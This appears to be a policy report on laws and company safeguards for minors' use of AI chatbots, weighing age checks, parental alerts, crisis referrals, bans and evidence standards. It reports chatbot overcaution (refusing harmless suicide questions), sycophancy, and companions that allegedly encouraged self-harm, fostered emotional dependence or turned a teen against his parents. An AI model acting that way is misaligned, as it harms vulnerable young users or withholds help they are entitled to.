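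The chatbot part of that package comes from the SAFE BOTs Act. It would require a chatbot to tell minors that it is not human, provide crisis resources and advise a break after three hours. It would apply when a company knew or "should have known" that a user was a minor, which is harder to evade than SB 243's requirement that the company knew. However, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026) generally defines a minor as someone under 17, not 18.

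Several senators called the House package "toothless", as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports, and in August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own. One dispute is over the "duty of care", a general obligation on online platforms to design their features with reasonable care for minors. The Senate's platform bill includes this duty, but the House replaced it with a duty to maintain reasonable policies.

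The two chambers also have to decide what happens to state laws. As introduced, the SAFE BOTs Act would have blocked states from legislating on the same matters. The version the House passed sets a minimum and lets states protect minors more strongly. The GUARD Act would also preserve state laws that are at least as protective. By contrast, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a broader draft in September that would override state AI laws.

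President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 discourages states from passing "onerous" AI laws and directs officials to propose a national framework to replace them. The order cannot repeal state laws by itself. JCOTS says that several states concentrated on minors because the order exempts "child safety protections". That exemption limits what officials may ask Congress to override, but it doesn't rule out federal court challenges to child safety laws by the government.

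Federal agencies may also supply some of the missing evidence. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's developer and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test companion chatbots, limit minors' use and inform parents of the risks. Such an inquiry can compel companies to disclose internal records, but it is not a finding that they broke the law.

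The SAFE BOTs Act would go further and order the US health department to run a four-year study of the risks and benefits of chatbots for minors' mental health. But if Congress passed the bill in 2027, the results would be very unlikely to arrive before 2031.

### Other countries

Australia regulates what a companion chatbot can discuss with a child. Industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner registered in September 2025 took effect in March 2026. They require companies whose chatbots can produce sexual content or material that encourages self-harm to use age assurance to keep minors from accessing such material. The penalty for a breach can reach A$49.5 million. The codes still allow teenagers to use companion chatbots, which the GUARD Act would forbid.

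Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with one another. Ofcom explained in an open letter in November 2024 that the act also covers chatbots that search the web, generate pornography or let users share their creations. That left out some chatbots that only hold private conversations. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The extension would cover encouraging suicide, which is illegal in Britain, but not most of New York's list, because behaviour such as flattering a lonely child is legal.

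The European Union has no law specifically about companion chatbots. Its AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in a way that distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. That could apply to a manipulative companion, but a regulator would have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely, which New York's attorney general does not have to do. Since August 2026 the Act has also required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent.

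The EU's new rules on product liability may matter more to families. From 9 December 2026, they treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological damage. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a defect caused the harm, a court can presume that it did once the claimant has shown that this is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. No US law described here gives families that kind of help.

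China's approach gives the state and parents more direct control. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules, which may still change, for AI that imitates human personality and forms emotional bonds. Under the draft, minors would need a guardian's consent to use such a service for emotional companionship, and guardians could receive safety alerts and limit the time spent. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a human employee would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. No US law described here requires a human to step in. Companies would have to undergo a security assessment once they reached a million registered users.

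## Would these protections work, and what would they cost?

Nobody has measured whether any of these safeguards prevents suicide or self-harm among minors. The existing evidence is about narrower questions, such as whether an age estimator recognises a teenager or whether a parent receives an alert, and the results so far are mixed. Some measures would also burden adults or deprive teenagers of something that helps them.

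### What companies have already done

OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025 and began estimating users' ages in January 2026. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and study features within the ordinary ChatGPT. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI applies these automatically to users who give an age between 13 and 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18.

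Character.AI first limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended those chats for them on 25 November 2025. They can still use the app to make stories and videos. Meta now blocks teenagers from using its AI characters unless a parent approves, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the US technology policy think tank ITIF. Google's Family Link lets parents block apps above a chosen age rating and see what their child downloads.

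The most thorough outside test is the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media runs. Its testers sent ChatGPT prompts from teenage accounts in July and early August 2026 and repeated them after the launch, sending more than 4,000 in total. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but several other protections failed. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe. OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

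Using the same prompts before and after makes this better evidence than a single round of tests. But OpenAI may have changed other parts of ChatGPT during those weeks, so the new mode may not have caused every difference.

### Notices and break reminders

Notices saying that a chatbot is not a person cost companies little and hardly inconvenience anyone. They might help a child who believes that a character is alive, as Garcia alleged her son did. But a teenager can know that a chatbot is a program and still be attached to it. ITIF expects people to treat the notices like cookie banners, which most people click through without reading.

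A break reminder that appears after three hours doesn't help a child who describes a crisis in the first 15 minutes, or one who has six half-hour chats in a day. Firm time limits would affect more children, but ITIF objects that the limits override parents' judgement and that children can get around them. A company could test whether reminders change anything by showing them to a random half of its users, but no company seems to have published such a trial.

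### Crisis referrals

Crisis lines reduce the immediate risk for people who call or text them, so referring someone to one is sensible. But people may not follow the advice. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier, collected written accounts from 53 US adults, none of whom reported using a crisis line. One participant was frustrated that "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline".

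This doesn't show that referrals are useless. Only four of the 53 described being actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot, and many of the others were upset about things like a family argument and may not have needed a crisis line. The sample is also small. If 3% of such people called, a group of 53 would still include no callers about one time in five. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and even 3% of them would be 36,000 people.

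Many of the 53 did something useful after the conversation. Ajmani and colleagues found that 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer.

A larger survey suggests that chatbots might do better to recommend talking to a friend. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had recently had mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. They reported associations as odds ratios, where 1 means no association.

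| What the chatbot suggested | What the person did | Odds ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional or crisis support | Contacted a professional | 1.09 (0.66–1.86) |
| Professional or crisis support | Contacted a trusted person | 0.91 (0.59–1.39) |
| A friend, relative or peer | Contacted a trusted person | 2.00 (1.34–3.49) |

The survey was cross-sectional, and someone who mentions a close friend to a chatbot is probably more likely both to receive that suggestion and to act on it. Most participants were also already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so they had less need of a referral to a professional. Still, the result is relevant to how ChatGPT for Teens should be scored. Fowler (2026), a member of Common Sense Media's staff, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* on the prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource.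 ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies before the launch and 23% afterwards, and referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. But it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. If trusted people are easier to turn to, that change may have made up for some of the loss. A chatbot could recommend both, though, and a teenager may have no trusted adult to turn to in the middle of the night.

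Connecting a suicidal user directly to a human would remove the need to make a call, but not everyone wants to be connected. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible responses to a suicidal message, 21.8% put an immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% put it last. Participants with more signs of risk had a weaker preference for crisis resources or a handoff over continued conversation. A fifth of participants had avoided professionals because they feared what might happen. One looked after a husband with Alzheimer's disease and worried about who would watch him if a hospital admitted her.

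Zuromski and colleagues point out that teenagers may also fear that a crisis service will tell their parents. Outside chatbots, programmes that ask what is stopping someone from seeking help, and then address that obstacle, have shown promise. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot can do the same for a young person.

### Estimating age

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) introduced a system that estimates age from signals such as how old the account is, when the person uses it, what they talk about and the age they gave. In OpenAI's testing it classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI's Adult Mode Hits Second Delay Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the share of adults the system misclassifies as minors.

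Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. If its age estimator mistakes 12% of the minors for adults and 5% of the adults for minors, 12,000 minors will get the adult version and 45,000 adults will get the teenage one. About a third of the people in the teenage version will then be adults, because the service has nine times as many adults as minors.

The company can make the estimator stricter or more lenient, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. Apart from the 12%, the rates below are invented to illustrate this.

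| Setting | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Minors in adult version | Adults in teenage version | Adults' share of the teenage version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 25% | 1% | 25,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Middle | 12% | 5% | 12,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
| Strict | 4% | 15% | 4,000 | 135,000 | 58% |

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so these numbers would be a thousand times larger if its users had the same mix of ages. The true number of missed minors would be lower, because the estimate matters only for minors who do not give their real age.

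The Youth AI Safety Institute found that the system could miss even obvious signs. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Then they repeatedly wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version. Adult testers may not use an account at the hours or in the ways a real teenager would, so the test doesn't measure how often the system misses teenagers, but the system shouldn't need those cues when a user repeatedly states their age.

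Estimating age from a face can look much more accurate when the test is whether someone is under 25, not under 18. ITIF cites a 99.3% success rate for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, a company that sells this service. In Yoti's published results, that figure is the share whom the software judged to be under 25. A service that used 25 as its cut-off would catch nearly everyone aged 13 to 17, but it would also have to ask most 18- to 24-year-olds for other proof of age.

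Adults have already complained about being placed in the teenage version of ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some felt the checks required to leave it invaded their privacy. OpenAI lifts the restrictions once users prove they are adults, but this is harder for those who lack identity documents or do not want to connect their name to their chats.

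### Privacy and the alternatives to checking everyone

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a company can be sure none of its users are under 18 only by checking every user's age. That means collecting documents or face scans that criminals can steal. Cato cites a breach that exposed about 70,000 identity documents the messaging platform Discord had collected to comply with a British age-check law.

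Rules that require deleting the data, like New York's, reduce this risk. But an adult who wants to discuss, say, an addiction without revealing who they are would still have worse options than today.

ITIF would avoid these checks with a "child flag" that parents switch on when they set up a child's device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to look for it. The flag protects adults' privacy well, but it does nothing for a child whose parents never set it. The conservative America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* proposes instead that app stores verify ages and pass the result to apps. That would reach more children, but the app stores would have to check far more people.

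### Parental controls and alerts

Parents know things about their child that no company does, and they can set rules that suit that child. Yet existing controls often depend on information that parents can't check. The America First Policy Institute describes a lawsuit by the mother of J.F., an autistic boy in Texas. His parents had blocked every app rated above 12+, but the app store rated Character.AI 12+, which let him download it at 15 without their knowledge. The family alleges that the app's chatbots encouraged him to cut himself and turned him against his parents.

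Perhaps few families will use the controls if they have to set them up themselves. OpenAI has not said what share of teenagers have linked their account to a parent's. In January 2024, Snapchat's chief executive told the US Senate that about 400,000 of the app's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their account to a parent's. Parents who don't know that their child uses a chatbot are especially unlikely to look for its settings. The America First Policy Institute therefore wants Congress to make a linked account the default for minors, with parents choosing how much they see.

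Alerting parents could matter a great deal in a case like Adam Raine's. According to his family's complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged more than 300 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody told his parents. OpenAI now promises to alert parents who have linked their account to their child's in some high-risk situations.

In the institute's tests, these alerts were unreliable. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen newly linked accounts, in one case for an hour, and no parent account received an alert. Fowler reports four alerts in the broader testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two, possibly for only part of the testing. OpenAI said afterwards that alerts can take several hours to start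 working on a newly linked account. A teenager in danger may need help sooner, and the testers also saw alerts fail well after those first hours.

A system that sends too many alerts would fail in a different way, because parents would soon stop reading them. The America First Policy Institute suggests alerting parents to words such as "depression", "anxiety", "sex" and "murder". A pupil studying *Macbeth* would trigger these alerts repeatedly.

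For some children, an alert is dangerous. A gay teenager may be asking a chatbot about being gay because his parents would throw him out if they knew. ITIF makes this argument against laws that require companies to keep logs of children's chats for parents to see, and adds that older teenagers need some privacy even from good parents. The risk extends beyond a few unusual families. In the survey of adolescents described earlier, those who had suffered more emotional abuse tended to be more dependent on AI, so a chatbot may matter most to some of the children who are least safe at home.

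An alert saying only that a child may be in danger reveals less than a transcript. A company could also let teenagers name another trusted adult, such as an aunt. But Zuromski and colleagues note that nobody has studied whether chatbots can recognise when involving a parent would put a child at risk. An exception for such children, like the one in California's law, works only if companies can identify them.

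### Less human, less flattering chatbots

Under OpenAI's rules for users under 18, ChatGPT should not claim to have feelings or consciousness, use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. The institute found no improvement in how ChatGPT talked about friendship. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to it too much, ChatGPT answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Bot Mutiny reports that ChatGPT had largely dropped the follow-up questions that prolong conversations but still invited teenagers to stay in other ways.

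The study features had similar gaps. During hours that parents had set aside for guided study, ChatGPT offered testers a button to show the answer 43% of the time, and testers could easily leave the guided mode. That is a serious flaw if the benefit of an AI tutor depends on pupils doing some of the work.

Limits on design have better experimental support than most of these measures, because researchers have shown that flattery affects how people treat others. Varadarajan and colleagues report that, of all the chatbot behaviours they asked about, sycophancy was most strongly linked with bad outcomes, while warmth was linked with good ones. Participants ranked honesty about uncertainty as the most important of seven qualities in a chatbot and emotional warmth as the least important, although they rated both highly. This suggests developers could remove much of the flattery without making a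 chatbot cold.

ITIF calls sycophancy a scapegoat. It cites research in which people preferred sycophantic chatbots even when the advice was bad, and argues that removing flattery would remove a reason people use them. But people can prefer things that are bad for them. ITIF makes a better point that flattery is hard to define, since one user might see ordinary politeness as flattery. It proposes letting parents choose the setting.

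Even ITIF objects to some features that keep children engaged, such as a companion that becomes "sad" when a child does not log in. It wants parental controls to cover these features, whereas Colorado has banned unpredictable rewards. Such features are probably the easiest to regulate, because a rule can describe them precisely and a child loses little without them.

### Bans for minors

A ban is the only measure that does not rely on chatbots behaving well, but it depends on age checks and blocks helpful conversations as well as harmful ones.

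In the survey of 202 adults with mental health problems, 74.8% said their conversations with AI were often or very often helpful or relieving, while 3.0% said they were often or very often harmful or destabilising. But 54.0% said a chatbot had at least once normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. Of the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year, 19 reported this. People with recent suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as the others but more harm, and younger adults reported more harm than older ones.

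If the same is true of teenagers, a ban would protect a vulnerable minority while taking help away from a larger group, and the minority would lose some real help too. ITIF stresses that chatbots are available at all hours and that much of rural America is short of mental health professionals. But the help may be less useful than it feels, and it may delay better help. Nobody has good evidence on either point for teenagers.

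In *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, the US digital rights group Public Knowledge favors Character.AI's approach over a legal ban because it lets young users keep a modified product. The group argues that the GUARD Act would let companies avoid making chatbots safer for everyone, as long as they kept children out. That may be too pessimistic, since companies would still face lawsuits from injured adults, but a ban would reduce the incentive to build chatbots suitable for 15-year-olds.

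Common Sense Media wants to keep minors off AI companions and, for now, ChatGPT. The American Psychological Association has called general chatbots "unpredictable" in a crisis, but it also considers AI literacy an "imperative" skill for teenagers. A teenager with no access to chatbots would have little chance to practise that skill.

### Where would the teenagers go?

Neither Character.AI nor outside researchers appear to have published data on where its teenage users went after November 2025. Some probably moved to another companion app or to ChatGPT, and others may have found something else to do. Without such data, it's impossible to tell whether the change made them safer.

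The closest evidence comes from age checks on pornography sites. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP, reports that after Louisiana and other states required these checks, some users disguised their location and others moved to sites that ignored the law. Such sites also gained many British visitors in the month after Britain began enforcing its own rules. But most of those visitors may have been adults who didn't want to show identification, so we can't infer much about minors from the figures. A teenager attached to one chatbot character would also find it harder to replace than a video.

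Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, argues that any control that makes children's use of AI more visible to parents or the state will lead some children to use it where neither can see. They can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Foreign websites offer these models with few safeguards, and no US law can remove them all. In Ball's example, parents block ChatGPT from doing homework, so their child has an unmonitored foreign service do it instead, and an unknown company gets the child's data.

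Whether this makes a law counterproductive depends on how many children leave and how much worse the alternatives are. Suppose a safeguard halves the risk for children who stay, while the services that others switch to are three times as risky as the original. If a share *d* of the children leave, the average risk compared with having no safeguard is

0.5 × (1 − d) + 3 × d

The average risk falls as long as fewer than 20% of children leave. If 10% leave, it falls by a quarter, though the children who leave are much worse off.

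The share of teenagers who leave probably differs greatly between safeguards. Few would abandon ChatGPT because it got better at recognising a crisis, since most would never notice. Many more might leave if it refused to write their essays, told their parents what they discussed or blocked them. Ball's argument is therefore a good reason to be wary of bans and close monitoring, but a weak reason to oppose better crisis responses.

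The NYU researchers do not think any approach avoids these trade-offs. A separate product for under-18s makes it clear what a child is using, but children may leave if it seems inferior. Filters let children and adults use the same product but will sometimes fail. Requiring companies to test for risks and report the results suits a product that writes new text each time, but regulators may find it hard to enforce. CSMaP expects lawmakers to combine several methods and remains sceptical of age-check laws in general.

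### Free speech

Ball also argues that a law about what a language model can say to people plainly regulates speech, and that Americans have a right to receive ideas as well as express them. How far that right extends to minors is unsettled. Public Knowledge accepts age checks for erotic chatbots, because the Supreme Court has allowed them for pornography, but opposes broader restrictions.

Cato raises the practical objection that an answer about how many calories to eat could help one teenager and harm another who is recovering from an eating disorder. ITIF fears that vague duties to prevent "harm" would lead cautious companies to remove useful information about suicide, sexuality or eating disorders. This concern is realistic, because chatbots already refuse some harmless questions about suicide.

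These objections are most serious for bans and for rules about what chatbots may discuss or how they may phrase their replies. They apply much less to crisis referrals, which only add information, and to parental alerts, which don't restrict the conversation. A teenager who expects an alert may still say less.

### Where opponents agree

Ball thinks it would be prudent to require large AI companies to detect or verify age, restrict content for minors and offer parental controls. ITIF opposes age checks for everyone but supports crisis protocols, meaningful parental controls and more research. The America First Policy Institute doubts that companies will act voluntarily, but most of its proposals would also give parents information and control. OpenAI and Common Sense Media even worked together on a ballot initiative in California, months before Common Sense Media called ChatGPT unsafe for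 children.

Cato, the main exception among these groups, also favours parental tools and education but thinks companies will develop the tools without a mandate because customers want them. The tests of OpenAI's alerts weaken that argument. Parents can't easily tell whether an alert system works until their child is in danger, so they may choose a product for a safeguard that fails. The America First Policy Institute would address this by making companies publish, every quarter, how often their safeguards intervene for minors and how often they miss a child at risk.

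## How much proof should a law need?

Legislators have to make decisions about chatbots years before anyone is likely to know how much they harm children on average. Some people think severe harm to a few children justifies acting now. Others fear that laws based on weak evidence will do damage and be hard to undo. The amount of proof needed depends partly on the law, because a ban requires far stronger evidence than a duty to report serious incidents.

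### The case for acting early

JCOTS recommended that Virginia regulate chatbots despite finding little evidence that they cause harm across the population. It argued that some users suffer extreme harm and that companies' voluntary measures have fallen short. It also warned that companies will keep the most useful data to themselves unless the law makes them disclose it.

JCOTS borrowed part of this argument from the debate over social media. The Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben reviewed more than 80 studies and research summaries and found only a small negative link between technology use and teenagers' well-being. But she and her colleagues told the British government that extreme harm to individual children warranted a response. Regulators recall a cot that strangles a few babies without first checking whether babies who sleep in cots are less healthy on average. That comparison is more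 convincing when a chat log shows a dangerous reply than when a teenager's mood slowly declines.

Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, add that slow research can benefit the companies being studied. According to a University of Cambridge summary, they describe a cycle in which companies spend too little on safety research, leaving the work to academics who lack money and data. Strong evidence of cause then arrives late or never, so governments struggle to regulate and companies have even less reason to pay for research.

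Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch describe a 2020 Meta experiment in their chapter of *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026). Meta asked a random group of users to leave Facebook for a week, and they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the work and dismissed the results as "tainted" by media coverage. That objection has some merit, since participants knew they had quit and may have expected to feel better. But outsiders could not judge it until a lawsuit made the results public five years later.

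*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) calls the demand for more evidence part of an industry "Deny and Delay Playbook". Tobacco companies did use that tactic, but independent scientists also ask for more evidence, and a request isn't wrong just because a company would welcome it.

Some campaigners want to make companies prove that a product is safe before children use it. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compares chatbots with car seats, which have to pass tests before sale. A crash test measures how well a car seat protects a child, which is its only purpose, but nobody has an equally good test for a chatbot. Until someone does, a strict requirement to prove safety would come close to a ban, as California's vetoed AB 1064 would have.

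### The case for restraint

Adults have often blamed new media for ruining children. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued in *Seduction of the Innocent* that comic books led children into delinquency. The US Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a code that banned vampires and werewolves, among other things. The last big publishers kept the code until 2011. In 2012 the researcher Carol Tilley used Wertham's own papers to show that he had altered and exaggerated his cases.

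Video games caused similar alarm. California banned the sale of violent games to minors in 2005, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in 2011, finding that the state's studies showed at best a correlation with very small effects.

These cases are good reasons to worry about rules that stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. They are weaker evidence that the alarm over chatbots is false, because people who list past false alarms tend to leave out the warnings that were right. Warnings about cigarettes and leaded petrol, for example, were correct, and governments acted on them too late.

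ITIF, a think tank, describes a "legislative reflex" to protect children from each new technology, but people outside industry and think tanks also argue for restraint. EFF, a US civil liberties group, stresses that social media gives LGBTQ+ teenagers a community they may lack at home. If a law takes that support away, the loss is hard to measure because nobody counts the teenagers who would have found it.

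The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the research on social media does not support causal claims about the whole population, and cautioned against strict age limits. The US Surgeon General's office looked at similar research and called for limits on all children's access. In the same volume as Haidt and Rausch, Sophie Lloyd-Hurwitz and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford compared these two reports with a third, from the American Psychological Association. They found that the reports shared less than 1% of their sources, and they warn that policies based on overstated evidence can cause unintended harm and damage trust in science.

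### The dispute over social media

Researchers have studied social media and adolescent mental health for more than a decade and still disagree. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge think social media has done serious damage, especially to girls. *The Case Against Social Media*, by Haidt and Rausch on After Babel, cites a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour.

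Twenge and two colleagues analysed a survey of over 270,000 students in 47 countries for the World Happiness Report. Girls in Western Europe who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost a point lower, out of 10, than those who used it for less than an hour. For boys, the gap was almost half a point in Western Europe and about zero elsewhere. The survey was cross-sectional, so it cannot establish whether heavy use caused the lower ratings.

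Candice Odgers, a psychologist at UC Irvine, says studies that follow teenagers over time don't show social media to be a major cause of their symptoms. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* reports that a recent study in Manchester found no detectable effect. It also cites a 2019 study by Orben and Przybylski of more than 350,000 adolescents, in which digital technology use explained 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Haidt and Rausch object that such figures mix social media with other technology, and girls with boys.

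Heavy users can have twice the risk of depression of other teenagers even when heavy use explains only about 0.4% of the variation in who is depressed. This would happen if a tenth of teenagers were heavy users, and 10% of heavy users were depressed, compared with 5% of everyone else. Heavy use explains so little of the variation because most depressed teenagers would not be heavy users.

Experiments should be better evidence of cause, but researchers also disagree about how to combine them. Haidt and Rausch report these results from trials in which people cut back on social media:

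| Experiments included | Average improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All 27 in a review by Chris Ferguson | 0.09 (plausibly −0.02 to 0.20) |
| Those in Ferguson's review that lasted under a week | −0.18 (people felt worse) |
| Those in Ferguson's review that lasted over a week | 0.16 |
| Sustained reductions, in another review | 0.22 |

Haidt and Rausch calculate that an improvement of 0.22 standard deviations would reduce the share of people with probable depression by about a third. The arithmetic is correct, since 7.7% of people score below the cut-off on the scale they use, and raising everyone's score by that much would leave 5.0% below it. Even an improvement of 0.09 would cut the share by about 16%, so a small average effect can matter a great deal. But the calculation assumes that an effect measured over a few weeks lasts and is the same for everyone.

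The experimental evidence on cutting back social media may not apply to children. Odgers and two colleagues looked for randomised experiments on this and found none that included anyone under 16, according to EducationHQ's *We don’t know how the social media ban will impact our kids*. A critic quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* points out that their paper is not a systematic review. The criticism is fair, but a single experiment that included under-16s would be enough to refute the finding.

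Trials can also miss effects on whole groups. A girl who quits social media alone may lose touch with her friends, while a whole class that quits might see more of each other. In one study that Haidt and Rausch cite, college students wanted to be paid to leave social media by themselves but were willing to pay for everyone to leave. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) therefore criticises reviewers who dismiss concerns about social media because trials find small effects. Orben co-wrote the paper, so a researcher can doubt the size of the average effect without doubting the case for acting.

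Studies of whole communities conflict too. Mental health at US colleges worsened by 0.09 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, according to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report*. In several countries, mental health also worsened where fast internet spread, though fast internet brought games and pornography as well as social media. But *The effect of municipality-level social media use on youth mental health*, a Norwegian study, concluded that reducing social media use across a municipality may not improve young people's mental health.

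In December 2025, Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms, without waiting for agreement. By March the share with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share using social media at all from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The regulator blamed the platforms' weak age checks. The ban has barely taken hold, so it can't yet show whether keeping children off social media helps them.

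### Are chatbots like social media?

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that chatbots and social media are not very similar. Most people on social media scroll through what others have made, whereas a chatbot does nothing until the user asks for something, which makes using it more creative. His description fits a pupil who builds a game with a chatbot, but it fits less well when a lonely teenager talks to a companion chatbot until three in the morning.

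Hinduja (2026), in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, distinguishes chatbots from social media because social media exposes children to other people, such as bullies and predators, and chatbots do not. He wants the strictest rules only for companion apps. Yet in his own survey, 60% of teenage chatbot users had turned to chatbots for friendship and 49% for emotional support. If those figures are right, much of what teenagers do with ordinary chatbots resembles what they do with companion apps. Hinduja partly accepts this, since he also wants laws to address how any assistant behaves late in a long conversation.

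The differences between chatbots and social media affect how much proof a law needs. A company's own system writes a chatbot's replies, so the company can correct a dangerous one more directly than Instagram can stop classmates being cruel. That makes narrow rules about replies easier to justify. The case for a general ban is weaker than it is for social media, because a teenager can give up a companion chatbot without losing her friends, so she has less need for everyone else to stop too. Homework may be an exception, if pupils feel they have to use AI because their classmates do.

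We can therefore learn little about chatbots from the effect sizes in social media research. The history of failed voluntary measures and withheld data is more relevant, particularly because Meta and Google also make chatbots.

### Different measures, different proof

Suppose legislators are choosing between two measures for the next five years. They score every effect that matters, from injuries to lost help, in the same units. The numbers here are illustrative.

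A duty to report serious incidents costs 2 units. If chatbots do serious harm, the reports reveal dangerous faults sooner and prevent 20 units of it. A ban for minors costs 60 units in lost help, learning and privacy, and prevents 100 units of harm if the harm is real. On average, a measure is worth its cost if

probability that the harm is real × harm prevented > cost

Reporting passes this test if the probability is above 10%, but the ban passes only if it is above 60%.

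| Probability that the harm is real | Net benefit of reporting | Net benefit of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1 | −55 |
| 20% | 2 | −40 |
| 50% | 8 | −10 |
| 65% | 11 | 5 |
| 80% | 14 | 20 |

At 65% the ban is better than doing nothing but worse than reporting, so a measure can pass the test and still be the wrong choice. People will also disagree about how many units to assign to each benefit and burden. Someone who gives a child's death more weight will accept weaker evidence for a ban, while someone who expects most teenagers to get around it will want stronger evidence, since adults would still bear the burden of the age checks.

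It also matters whether legislators can undo a mistake. Suppose that after one year they learn for certain whether the harm is real, and repeal the ban if it is not. The loss from a mistaken ban then falls from 60 units to 12, and the probability of harm needed to justify the ban falls from 60% to about 23%. But this is a reason to ban first only if the ban itself produces the evidence. If a study could provide the same answer without a ban, it would be better to wait for the study unless the probability was already above 60%.

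Orben and Matias propose something similar, called "minimum viable evidence". Panels of experts or members of the public would decide how much evidence of harm justifies testing a remedy, and would require less if a company had obstructed researchers. This would stop companies from benefiting by obstructing research. The rule is sensible for testing a safeguard, but obstruction alone is a poor reason for a permanent ban, because it doesn't show that the product is harmful.

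### Laws that produce evidence

A law can include an expiry date, so that its supporters have to make their case again. California's moratorium on AI toys, for example, lasts four years. But an expiry date produces no data by itself, and legislators may renew a law out of habit. The expiry date would work better if the law stated what researchers will measure and what result would count as failure.

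Introducing a safeguard in stages creates a comparison group. Facebook opened to one US college after another between 2004 and 2006, which let researchers compare students who had access with students who did not yet have it. Legislators could create such a group deliberately by requiring companies to apply a new safeguard to randomly chosen accounts first and to everyone else six months later. Some children would have to wait for the safeguard, so this approach suits measures whose benefit is in doubt.

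Australia's social media ban for under-16s began everywhere on the same day. The regulator is tracking the results for two years, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026), but a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the ban's effects from those of other changes, such as a new school year. Another study, of 408 adolescents, included some aged 16 and 17, whom the ban does not cover. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. Comparing the two groups is more informative than looking at the fall alone, though older teenagers may differ in other ways.

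Laws can also make companies share data. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to give approved researchers access to some of their data, and Hinduja wants a similar right in the US. JCOTS recommends that Virginia collect risk assessments and incident reports and review them after a year. That is long enough to find out whether the reports are useful, but far too short to tell whether the law prevents suicides.

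Orben and Matias also suggest adding information about technology's role to existing records, such as death records. If investigators recorded chatbot use after every teenage suicide, not only when a family suspected a chatbot, researchers could estimate what share of those who died were daily users.
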